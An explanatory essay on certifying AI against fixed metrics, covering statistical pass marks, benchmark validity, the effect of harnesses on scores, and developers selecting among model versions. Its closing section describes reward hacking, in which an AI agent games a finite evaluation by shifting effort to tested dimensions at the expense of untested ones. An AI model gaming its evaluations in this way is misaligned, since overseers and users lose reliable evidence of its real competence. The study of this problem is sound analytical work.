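# Can a standardized competence metric for AI produce over-fitted systems and false assurance?

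## What it means to certify an AI system against a fixed metric

In certification, an assessor checks a product against a published requirement and states in writing whether it passed. Aircraft software has been certified for decades, but certification of artificial intelligence (AI) is newer. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers by the harm they could do. Makers of high-risk systems must show before sale that those systems meet the law's requirements, and an outside body must check some of them. Commercial assessors also sell voluntary certificates to companies that want to reassure their customers.

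Much of this checking concerns documents and procedures, such as whether a company keeps logs or has appointed a responsible officer. Some researchers and regulators would prefer a standard that a computer can apply by running tests and comparing the score with a pass mark. Such a standard uses a competence metric, a rule that turns a system's results on specified tests into a number meant to show how well it can do a kind of work. The standard is fixed if its tests, scoring and pass mark stay the same for every applicant over some period.

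Critics fear that a fixed standard would defeat its own purpose. They argue that developers would build systems to earn the certificate, that these systems would do badly when conditions differed from the test, and that people would trust them too much.

### The parts of a certificate

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that summarises discharge letters, which go to a patient's family doctor after a hospital stay. The hospital starts by requiring that the summaries be accurate enough for a family doctor to rely on. Researchers call "accurate enough" a construct, a property that people can't observe directly and must infer from measurements.

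So someone writes a specification. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) takes the distinction between requirements and specifications from software engineering. A requirement concerns what should happen in the world, while a specification restates it through data sets or metrics that people can check. Here the specification might be that each summary lists every change of medication and contradicts nothing in the letter. This already leaves out part of the requirement, because a summary could satisfy both conditions and still bury an urgent blood test in its last line.

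Certification next requires a test set and a scoring rule. The test set might be 1,000 old letters on which doctors have marked the medication changes, and the score might be the percentage of summaries without an omission or a contradiction. Somebody also has to choose a pass mark, say 95 per cent, because it can't be calculated from the letters. An assessor runs version 3.2 of the software, finds that 962 summaries had neither error, and issues the certificate, a formal statement that a named version of a system met a standard.

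The certificate establishes only that version 3.2 scored at least 95 per cent on those letters, under that rule, on one date. The hospital's buyer wants to know how the software will handle next year's letters from her own wards, perhaps after the vendor has moved on to version 3.4. Validity is the degree to which a score supports a conclusion drawn from it, and it can differ from one conclusion to the next. A score of 96.2 per cent may be good evidence about routine letters from the hospitals in the sample but poor evidence about letters from a children's ward that was not sampled.

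Buyers can find out some of this by asking. The trade publication Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* suggests four questions: what the assessor examined, which requirements the assessor used, who did the work, and what others will recognise the certificate for. A buyer worried about the critics' argument would also ask whether the developer had seen the test beforehand.

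### Why people want a number

The case for a computable standard starts with the inconsistency of current AI assurance. In July 2025 the digital director of BSI, the British Standards Institution, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and of radically different levels of assessment. Hundreds of firms in the UK offer AI assurance, and AI developers provide many of the services. BSI sells assessments too, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. Still, a buyer can at least compare two products scored on the same test, which is hard to do with certificates from firms that use different methods.

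A second assessor can also try to reproduce a number. Levy and Perl (2026) stress in *Bounding the Black Box* that repeating the test under the same published conditions either confirms or defeats the original certificate, while process documents make no claim about the system's behaviour that anyone could refute. A fixed scoring rule also leaves the assessor less room for discretion, provided that outsiders can see the rule, which is not always the case. TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection company, has developed a catalogue of requirements for certifying machine-learning applications, but according to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), the catalogue is not public, so outside auditors cannot certify anything with it. Publishing it would solve that problem, but would also show every applicant what to aim at.

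Levy and Perl find that neither the AI Act nor the main American and Council of Europe frameworks define "acceptable risk" in numbers. Aviation does define it numerically, requiring that a safety-critical function such as flight control fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per working hour, or one failure in a billion hours. Levy and Perl compare choosing such a figure to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts a certain number of accidents in exchange for mobility. Choosing the figure still involves a value judgement, but stating it puts that judgement on record, where people can dispute it.

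The AI Act creates demand for metrics because its requirements are broad and, as Roth and colleagues point out, it leaves the detail to standards organisations. In their view, this arrangement tacitly assumes that every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately, and that adapting a system to satisfy the metric will not harm the system's overall performance. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to supply the metrics. Their framework, COMPL-AI, translates the Act's requirements into measurable technical ones for large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) and adds a suite of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

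The public appears to like the idea of a seal. ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* reports a German survey of 1,009 people in autumn 2026, in which 73 per cent called voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. Asked whom they trusted most to check AI safety reliably, 55 per cent named independent testing organisations and 6 per cent named the manufacturers. The survey was commissioned by the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies, which sell the seals.

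### What assessors test today

Few certificates on the market come close to combining just a test, a numerical score and a pass mark. BSI announced three schemes on 14 October 2026 that show how these parts can appear separately.

BSI's AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models is the one that measures outputs. According to Biometric Update, BSI tests a finished application, such as a chatbot or summarisation tool, together with the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails. The tests can cover the correctness of answers, factual consistency, relevance to the context, toxicity and the quality of summaries. The customer receives an independent evaluation with strengths and areas for improvement, but the description mentions no pass mark or certificate. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* advertises testing against "defined, measurable criteria" under the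 line "Prove that the LLM you have adapted can be trusted," although trust covers much more than relevance or toxicity.

BSI's AI Risk Management Assessment ends in a certificate, a technical report and a BSI Mark of Trust. It examines how well a company identifies, controls and manages the risks of a particular product, using a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894. A buyer should not read the assessment as a performance score.

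The remaining scheme covers high-risk biometric systems, including remote identification and emotion recognition. Assessors review technical documents, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and data sets. The scheme is currently a pilot that helps companies prepare, because BSI does not yet have the official designation it needs to issue the regulatory certificate. The legal deadline for these systems has moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Beyond this launch, BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists an audit of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), which includes tests of safety, security and reliability.

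Germany's TÜV companies will start regular operation of a joint certification programme in 2027, after pilots with a software firm, the Baden-Württemberg police and a care-advice service. It offers three certificates. AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category. For AI Risk Coverage, assessors examine the risks of a specific use and check how the provider limits them, both in the documents and on site. AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as robustness to unexpected inputs.

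TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate may be the closest to the quantitative ideal. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) described it as the only commercial certificate at the time that covered the quality of the finished product as well as the development process. The certificate requires developers to define the application domain statistically, in effect to state which population of cases the test sample represents. The paper reports that implementing and documenting the certificate's principles pushed even advanced developers to their limits.

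A standard can carry legal weight without relying on a performance score. SecurityBrief UK reports that BS EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard, gives companies that use it a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Over-fitting and two old laws

A teacher picks twenty words from a list of 2,000 and sets the same twenty as a spelling test every Friday. A pupil who can spell 60 per cent of the list scores about 12 in the first week. She learns the twenty words at home and scores 20 in the second. If the teacher had picked twenty new words, the pupil would have scored about 12 again.

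That is over-fitting to the test, an improvement on the test that does not carry over to fresh tasks of the same kind. The pupil hasn't cheated. Over-fitting can also be partial. She may have picked up a rule about double consonants along the way, in which case some of her gain is real. Only a test on new words, not her score of 20, can show how much.

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in summer 2026, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco give the example of programmers who write long, repetitive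 programs because their managers judge them by lines of code.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related point slightly earlier in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented in Hungary in May 1974. He argued that the more a quantitative indicator is used in social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it monitors. School achievement tests were among his examples. He thought they can be good indicators under ordinary teaching, but once the scores become the goal, they lose that value and damage the teaching as well.

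Campbell's law therefore covers a second kind of harm, the loss of time for more useful work. Goodhart's law explains why the Friday score stops being informative. Campbell's law also covers the evenings the pupil spent on twenty words when she could have been reading. Similarly, an AI developer might spend months on the test letters and no time on the urgent blood tests.

Both laws describe tendencies without giving a rate or threshold, so quoting them settles nothing about a particular test. Gasser and colleagues believe that AI strengthens the tendency because benchmark results can feed directly into a model's training signal, with no human in between who might misunderstand or ignore the test. This holds where developers use the results to train or select models. A model can learn much less from a test that an outside assessor keeps secret and runs once.

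### The worry as three claims

The critics' argument works best as three separate claims, because each can be true while the others are false.

The optimisation claim is that developers will work towards the certificate. They will do so only if the certificate is worth having and they know enough about the test to aim at it. This is worrying only if there is an easier way to raise the score than by raising competence. If the easiest way to pass is to build better software, optimisation serves the standard's purpose. Roth and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that people optimise what they measure. Of 74 research papers that measured an additional property such as fairness or robustness, 62 also tried to improve the measured value, though these were academic projects with no certificate at stake.

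The brittleness claim concerns the systems themselves. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those of the test, and a difference between the cases in the test and the cases in use is called distribution shift. Rigidity can mean that a system follows the tested rule where the situation calls for something else, as when the hospital's software lists a medication change that a doctor reversed an hour later. It can also mean that the design stops changing, because the vendor holds back a repair in version 3.3 to keep the certificate for version 3.2. The claim is true only if real use differs from the test in ways that affect behaviour and certification leaves systems worse off than they would otherwise have been, since plenty of uncertified software is brittle too.

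False assurance is confidence in a certified system that exceeds what the evidence behind the certificate supports. It does harm when people act on it, for example by no longer spot-checking summaries. Even an honestly earned certificate can create false assurance if people conclude too much from a pass, while an over-fitted one is harmless if every buyer discounts it. Biometric Update cites research in which 67 per cent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. Certificates therefore probably do increase trust, but this figure doesn't show whether they increase it too much.

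### Three camps

People who disagree about fixed metrics mostly disagree about how much a sample of tests can establish. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulation built on benchmarks cannot work at present, and contrasts AI testing with car crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed, because engineers know which physical causes matter. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models, so a good score does not establish limits on a model's behaviour outside the test, and approval based on benchmarks "risks conferring false assurance".

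Levy and Perl accept that criticism of benchmarks but draw the opposite practical conclusion, that systems should be certified quantitatively. A public authority would first set a tolerable failure rate and a range of inputs, and a statistical test would then determine whether the system stays within that rate. The two positions are closer than they look, since Gadi Perl co-wrote both papers, but they differ on whether anyone can describe the inputs a system will meet well enough to sample from them.

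Gasser and colleagues would keep the metrics and change how institutions govern them. They expect every metric to decay under pressure. They want to replace the single score with several measures that constrain one another, and to give every major evaluation framework a sunset clause, so that the framework lapses unless someone shows that it still measures what it was built to measure.

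## What a passed test proves and what it leaves out

A tester can estimate an upper limit on how often a system fails, without understanding how it works, by running it on randomly drawn cases and counting the failures. This old result in statistics is the best argument for using numbers to certify AI, because engineers can't work out a neural network's behaviour from its weights the way they can inspect conventional software line by line.

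### How many successes are enough

Suppose a regulator will tolerate one failure in 1,000 uses, and an assessor runs n random cases without seeing any failure. The system might still be worse than the regulator allows and have passed by luck. Call its true failure rate p. Each case then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and if the cases are independent, all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor chooses a small probability δ of being fooled in this way, and needs enough cases that

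(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(δ). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest sufficient number of cases is

n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives 2,994.2, so the assessor needs 2,995 cases without a failure. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses, or more often, would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. Statisticians describe a pass as supporting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. This does not mean that the particular system has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. If nearly all submitted systems are bad, most of those that pass may be bad ones that passed by chance.

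The formula applies equally to a chatbot and a brake controller. At 95 per cent confidence, n, the number of cases the system must pass without a failure, is roughly three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, an assessor who plans from the start to allow one failure needs about 4,740 cases instead of 2,995.

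All this depends on how she runs the test. She must draw the cases at random from real use, including children's wards. The cases must also be independent, which letters by the same three doctors may not be, because they may share the same habits. The system must stay the same between the test and its use. The scoring must be correct. If it misses half of all failures, a limit of 1 in 1,000 is actually 1 in 500. And the developer must get only one attempt, because resubmitting until a version passes gives many chances to pass by luck.

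### A score of 180 out of 200

Most tests allow more than one failure. A hypothetical standard might have 200 items, such as letters to summarise, and a pass mark of 180. A system that scores exactly 180 got 90 per cent right on the test, but this does not prove that it will get 90 per cent right in use.

A system with a true success rate of 85.8 per cent would reach 180 about one time in twenty. So a single score of 180 supports, at 95 per cent confidence, a true rate of only about 86 per cent or more, and only under the same assumptions as before. To support a true rate of 90 per cent, the system would have to get 188 items right. Luck can also hurt a developer, since a system whose true rate is exactly 90 per cent passes only about 56 per cent of the time.

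More items help, but slowly. A score of 1,800 out of 2,000 supports a true rate of about 89 per cent or more, so using ten times as many items raises that minimum by about three percentage points.

### From a formula to a certificate

Levy and Perl describe a full certification procedure that uses related statistics. They illustrate it with a car's emergency braking system, which relies on a neural network to spot pedestrians in camera images. The illustration contains no measured results, but it shows what each party would have to do.

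The regulator and the developer first choose a tolerable failure rate, here the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They also set how much glare, lens scratching and random noise from an ageing sensor the network must withstand. The probability of failure under each disturbance is weighted by how often the car meets it, and the total must not exceed 10⁻⁹. The network is therefore allowed a higher probability of failure with a scratched lens than with sensor noise, because scratches are rare and the noise is always present.

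The developer then collects images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian. For each image, a program called RoMA makes many slightly disturbed copies and records how much confidence the network gives to the strongest wrong answer. If these figures follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a random disturbance would cause an error. This lets it estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample. An extension called gRoMA averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. The network receives a certificate only if the total stays within the tolerable rate.

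Hoeffding's inequality makes few assumptions about the scores, so the margin is wide. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, it requires about 1.5 million cases even if the average failure rate in the sample is zero, against 2,995 for the simpler zero-failure formula. Levy and Perl admit that such bounds are "notoriously conservative" and could keep safe systems off the market. They also say that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance for the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence. That limit would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which nobody could collect. Even the zero-failure formula would require 4.6 billion trials without a failure. Sampling can therefore support a claim about one failure in a thousand, but not one about the aviation limit.

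The example has two further gaps. It sets the limit per hour but measures failures per image, so someone would have to convert one into the other. And because the developer starts from images the network got right, the calculation leaves out pedestrians the network misses in clear conditions. The certificate would show only that glare rarely spoils a correct detection, not that the car rarely misses a pedestrian.

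Researchers have checked RoMA against exact calculations on small networks of 300 neurons for avoiding aircraft collisions. Its estimates were within 1 per cent of the true values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That accuracy is encouraging for ordinary tolerances, but much too coarse to measure a failure rate of one in a billion.

The method is harder to apply to language models. When researchers added random typing errors to sentences, the confidence figures often didn't follow a bell curve, so the method could offer no formal guarantee, although in one comparison its estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. Levy and Perl suggest changing the disturbances in such cases, for instance from typing errors to words of similar meaning. This may make a formal guarantee possible, but a hospital whose doctors make typing errors would then hold a certificate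 that covers changes in wording instead of typing errors.

In *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, Floridi (2025) suspects, but hasn't proved, that the wider the range of inputs a system accepts, the less certain anyone can be that it makes no errors. His advice to report coverage and confidence together, instead of a single score, is sensible even if he is wrong.

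Levy and Perl limit their certificate to the agreed conditions and disturbances, and it covers neither fairness nor deliberate attacks. If the weather goes beyond what the assessor tested, a monitor in the car should trigger a fallback manoeuvre. The developer needs a new certificate whenever he materially updates the system or its conditions of use change. The assessor then repeats the sampling against the same limits, without needing to see inside the network.

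### Right on the test and wrong everywhere else

From 2008, Volkswagen built small diesel cars whose engines ran differently during emissions tests. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) uses this case to introduce a short proof that a finite test can establish little when the developer knows what is on it.

If a task has infinitely many possible inputs and at least two possible answers, then for any finite test, however long, there exists a model that answers every test item correctly and every other input incorrectly. This model scores 100 per cent on the test. If the test items make up 0.1 per cent of the inputs it receives in use, it fails on the other 99.9 per cent.

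This is consistent with the calculation with 2,995 trials, which assumes that the assessor draws the cases after the developer has finished, so the developer can't have built in the answers. Buchsbaum and colleagues drop that assumption because a developer may know the test in advance, as Volkswagen presumably knew the emissions test when it designed its engines. Their proof describes a worst case and gives no estimate of how close real systems come to it.

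Learning theory offers a partial solution. If a developer picks a model from a sufficiently simple class, good results on a random sample tend to carry over to new cases, even though the developer used that sample to choose. Buchsbaum and colleagues doubt that regulators could rely on this, because the assessor would have to verify that the manufacturer never tried a model outside the class during development.

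### Fixed questions and similar questions

A score can mislead even when the developer has done nothing to inflate it, because a test contains only some of the possible questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions that resemble them.

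In the invented standard, a system that would get the same 180 of the 200 items right every time has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 90 per cent. The 86 per cent figure estimates its generalized accuracy, and is sound only if the 200 items are a random sample of the wider population.

The researchers ran 22 leading language models on three well-known benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the work, explains that the margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the broader population of questions, because they account for the choice of questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the broader population. In that case, a buyer who picks the higher scorer may be choosing it because the benchmark's questions happened to favor it.

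The researchers also used a statistical model that separates how difficult each question is from how capable each system is. It gives narrower margins of error but requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. It also reveals differences that an average hides. A group of models averaged roughly the same score, about 83 per cent, on a set of word problems about small tables and on a set of logical arguments. On the tables, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their performance varied more from one question to the next than it did on the arguments. A hospital could learn to watch for the kinds of letter that software regularly gets wrong, but it has less defence against software that summarises the same letter correctly one day and wrongly the next.

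Generalized accuracy still measures performance only on questions like those in the benchmark. Its margin of error does not account for whether those questions resemble the work a buyer has in mind.

### From the requirement to the test

Software that copied out the whole discharge letter would meet the hospital's specification perfectly and save no one any time. Roth and colleagues call this specification overfitting, which happens when a developer improves a specified metric at the expense of the requirement behind it or of the system's main task. They give a similar example from work on robustness, where a model can resist every attempt to change its answer by always returning the same one, which makes it useless.

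Their survey shows how rarely researchers fully guard against the problem. Keyword searches of major conferences and journals produced 1,172 papers from 2018 to mid-2023, of which 442 proposed a way to measure or improve an additional property such as robustness or fairness. Roth and colleagues chose the most cited papers for each year and field, which left 74. Of the 62 that tried to improve the extra metric, 16 included no analysis that could reveal specification overfitting, and six did not report how well the system still did its main task. Only two of the 74 both compared several extra metrics and examined the main task closely.

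Advice on how to use the metrics was even rarer. Fifty-nine of the papers made no recommendation to developers, and only one gave a concrete procedure. Thirty stated the scope or limits of their method. A standards committee that borrows a metric from this literature will rarely find instructions for using it. The survey counts what researchers checked and reported, so it doesn't measure how often specification overfitting happens.

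This matters for the AI Act, which Roth and colleagues read as assuming that metrics are accurate and harmless. Fairness is a hard case because researchers have proposed several ways to measure it, and Roth and colleagues cite a 2017 result that no method can satisfy three of the common ones at once. A committee has to choose a measure, and a developer who optimises for it may make the system less fair by another definition. The choice also has legal force because systems that meet the Act's official standards are presumed to comply with the law. Roth and colleagues expect this presumption to make liability claims against the systems' makers much harder.

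Would existing research benchmarks be a better basis for certificates? Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, an Oxford-led review. They started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them down using keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts read the remaining ones.

About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most cases readers could not tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance.

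The sampling figures are the strongest reason not to treat such scores as guarantees. Only 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and only 7.0 per cent used it exclusively. The calculation with 2,995 trials assumes random sampling, so it doesn't apply to the great majority of them. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues explain that taking questions from a convenient source can distort a test. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators will use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that does well on its questions may still make mistakes with larger numbers.

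These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, and a benchmark may be better than the article that describes it. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics, but they question treating its score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

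Safety benchmarks share these faults and have others. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only risks their designers had defined beforehand. About 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of cases with a good or bad outcome, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

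A proportion of this kind also depends on the mix of cases. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those for sexual content. The difference is much larger under their formula, by which the model would comply with a self-harm request about once in 91,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 111. (The paper gives a much lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test ones, and it doesn't account for how much worse one kind of failure may be than the other.

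### The model and its test setup

Even a well-chosen test measures more than the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores compare the number of actions a player uses with a human baseline, so they are not simply the share of games completed.

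The Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for models from every company, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories instead of dropping them. Changing the harness affected Astra's score more than changing its reasoning effort did. Across six reasoning-effort settings, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, and between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

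Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and a summary of its history. OpenAI's researchers argue that evaluators should use these settings because customers do. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but the argument is good if a buyer wants to know how the product will perform. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because every model then works under the same conditions.

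Almost at once, people began comparing scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself published, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, while Astra's 99.9 per cent came from a different one. If a regulator set a pass mark of 90 per cent on this benchmark, Astra would fail with one harness and pass with the other, so a certificate would have to name the harness as well as the model.

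## How optimising for the certificate separates the score from the competence

Choosing a favourable harness is one way to raise a score without making a model better at its work. A developer who wants a certificate can also submit whichever of many versions scored highest by luck, move effort from untested work to tested work, learn about the test from its scores, or optimise for an imperfect measure until it stops tracking competence. Most of these methods require no dishonesty, and some can happen unintentionally.

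### Submitting the best of twenty versions

Take the invented standard again, with 200 items and a pass mark of 180. A system with a true success rate of 85 per cent ought to fail, and it usually does. If the items are a random sample, its chance of getting at least 180 right is

P = Σ C(200, k) × 0.85ᵏ × 0.15²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 180 to k = 200,

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items it gets right. The sum comes to 0.0255, so such a system passes about once in 39 attempts.

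A developer could instead train twenty versions, each with a true rate of 85 per cent, test them all and submit the one with the highest score. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0255)²⁰, or about 40 per cent. The highest of the twenty scores has a median of 179, although every version, including any that earns the certificate, would average 170 over many tests.

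Versions of the same model usually share training data and make many of the same mistakes, which weakens the effect. Twenty identical copies would pass or fail together, so the chance would stay at 2.5 per cent. For versions that differ, the chance depends on how strongly their scores would correlate if the assessor drew new items. Approximating the scores by a bell curve gives a chance of about 8 per cent for a correlation of 0.90 and about 23 per cent for 0.46.

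Both correlations come from a single family of five models examined in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026). The models had taken two benchmarks: GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems, and MMLU, which has 14,042 general knowledge questions. Pooling all the questions gave a correlation of 0.90. But public leaderboards often rank models by the average of their benchmark scores, which gives the short benchmark as much weight as the long one. GSM8K then produces 91 per cent of the chance variation in the average. The models agreed less on GSM8K, so their average scores correlated at only 0.46.

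An assessor who relied on the pooled figure would badly underestimate how much a developer could gain by choosing among versions. The correction also depends on what counts as a new version of the test. When Yang and Chen simulated drawing new MMLU subjects instead of new questions, the correlation of the average scores rose to 0.92.

Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tried. Yang and Chen cite a documented case in which Meta privately tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on a comparison platform and released the best. If a developer tested 27 independent versions of the 85 per cent system, there would be an even chance that at least one passed the invented standard. Since nobody can correct for an unknown number of attempts, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts a published lead could survive under each assumed correlation.

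Scores at the top of a leaderboard can be inflated even when every developer submits a single model, because luck partly determines which model leads. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The two tied leaders scored 79.2 per cent, of which about 0.9 percentage points was luck. Seven of the thirteen increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't reduce it, because it comes from chance and not from knowledge of the test.

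Choosing the highest scorer can also bring a real improvement. If the twenty versions differ in their true success rates, the highest scorer is probably one of the better ones. When true rates vary about as much as scores vary by luck, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average version is real. The developer gets a better system than she would have by choosing at random, but the improvement is smaller than the scores indicate.

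### Moving effort to the tested work

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Their model also explains why a certificate might change what a developer works on. Suppose the makers of the discharge-letter software can put effort a₁ into listing medication changes, which the test measures, and effort a₂ into making urgent blood tests prominent, which it doesn't.

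In a stripped-down version of the model, each unit of tested effort brings a reward v through the certificate. Each unit of untested effort is worth 1 to the developer anyway, perhaps because it protects the firm's reputation. The cost of the two efforts is

½a₁² + ½a₂² + k·a₁·a₂

The number k, between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. It is positive if work on one makes the other more expensive, for instance because both need the same engineers. It is negative if work on one makes the other cheaper, as when software that reads doctors' abbreviations better improves on both. The developer maximises v·a₁ + a₂ minus the cost, which gives

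a₁ = (v − k) / (1 − k²) and a₂ = (1 − k·v) / (1 − k²)

Suppose the certificate becomes more valuable and v rises from 1 to 1.5. If k is 0.5, tested effort doubles from 0.67 to 1.33 and untested effort halves from 0.67 to 0.33. If k is zero, untested effort doesn't change, and if k is −0.5, it rises from 2 to 2.33. A more valuable certificate therefore reduces untested effort only when the two kinds of work compete (k > 0).

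Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when tasks do compete, an employer who can't measure one of them should weaken the rewards for the other. So if a test covers only part of the job, a regulator might do less harm with a certificate of modest value than with one required for sale. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) adapts the model to a benchmark designer and an AI laboratory. In this version, the weight of each benchmark item depends on its value to society, the laboratory's cost of improving on it and the risk that noisy scores impose on the laboratory.

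Entrants in machine-learning competitions face the same choice. In the model in *Performance Manipulation* (2026), they put too much effort into mechanical work that raises their measured score, at the expense of the creative work the organisers want. AI tools have made the mechanical work easier, which increases the temptation to favour it.

### The finite-evaluation theorem

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask idea to AI agents themselves. Reward hacking means achieving a high measured score without doing what the designer wanted. Their argument rests on five assumptions, which they call axioms:

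- The quality of a piece of work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
- Any evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
- An agent with several tools has extra dimensions of quality, because the tools must also work well together.

They then describe the agent as if it gave each tested dimension a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w and each untested dimension a weight of (1 − λ)w. Here w is the dimension's real value, r is its reward in the evaluation, and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. More effort always improves a dimension, but with diminishing returns.

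In a small example with one tested and one untested dimension, w and r are both 1, λ is 0.5, and quality grows with the square root of effort. Splitting effort equally would maximise total quality. The agent instead gives 80 per cent of its effort to the tested dimension and 20 per cent to the untested one, which makes total quality 5 per cent lower than that maximum.

In their first proposition, Wang and Huang claim that this kind of loss always occurs under the first four axioms if λ is above zero. They claim that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an untested dimension, and that the overall result is always worse than the ideal. Their proof works when every dimension gets some effort, both in the ideal and from the agent, and in that case the agent gives every untested dimension strictly less than the ideal. The same mathematics would describe a company dividing its engineers'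 time if it responded to a certificate in this way. Wang and Huang also claim the result for cases where some dimensions get no effort, but there it can fail. If the ideal is to spend all effort on the tested dimension, the agent does exactly that and nothing is lost.

Even where the proposition holds, it compares the agent with an ideal use of the same effort, which an uncertified developer might not have achieved. A developer may also do more work to earn a certificate. In the small example, 11 per cent more effort would restore total quality to the original ideal, even with the lopsided split. The untested dimension would recover fully only if total effort rose to two and a half times its original level, so a hospital that cared mainly about urgent blood tests might still be worse off.

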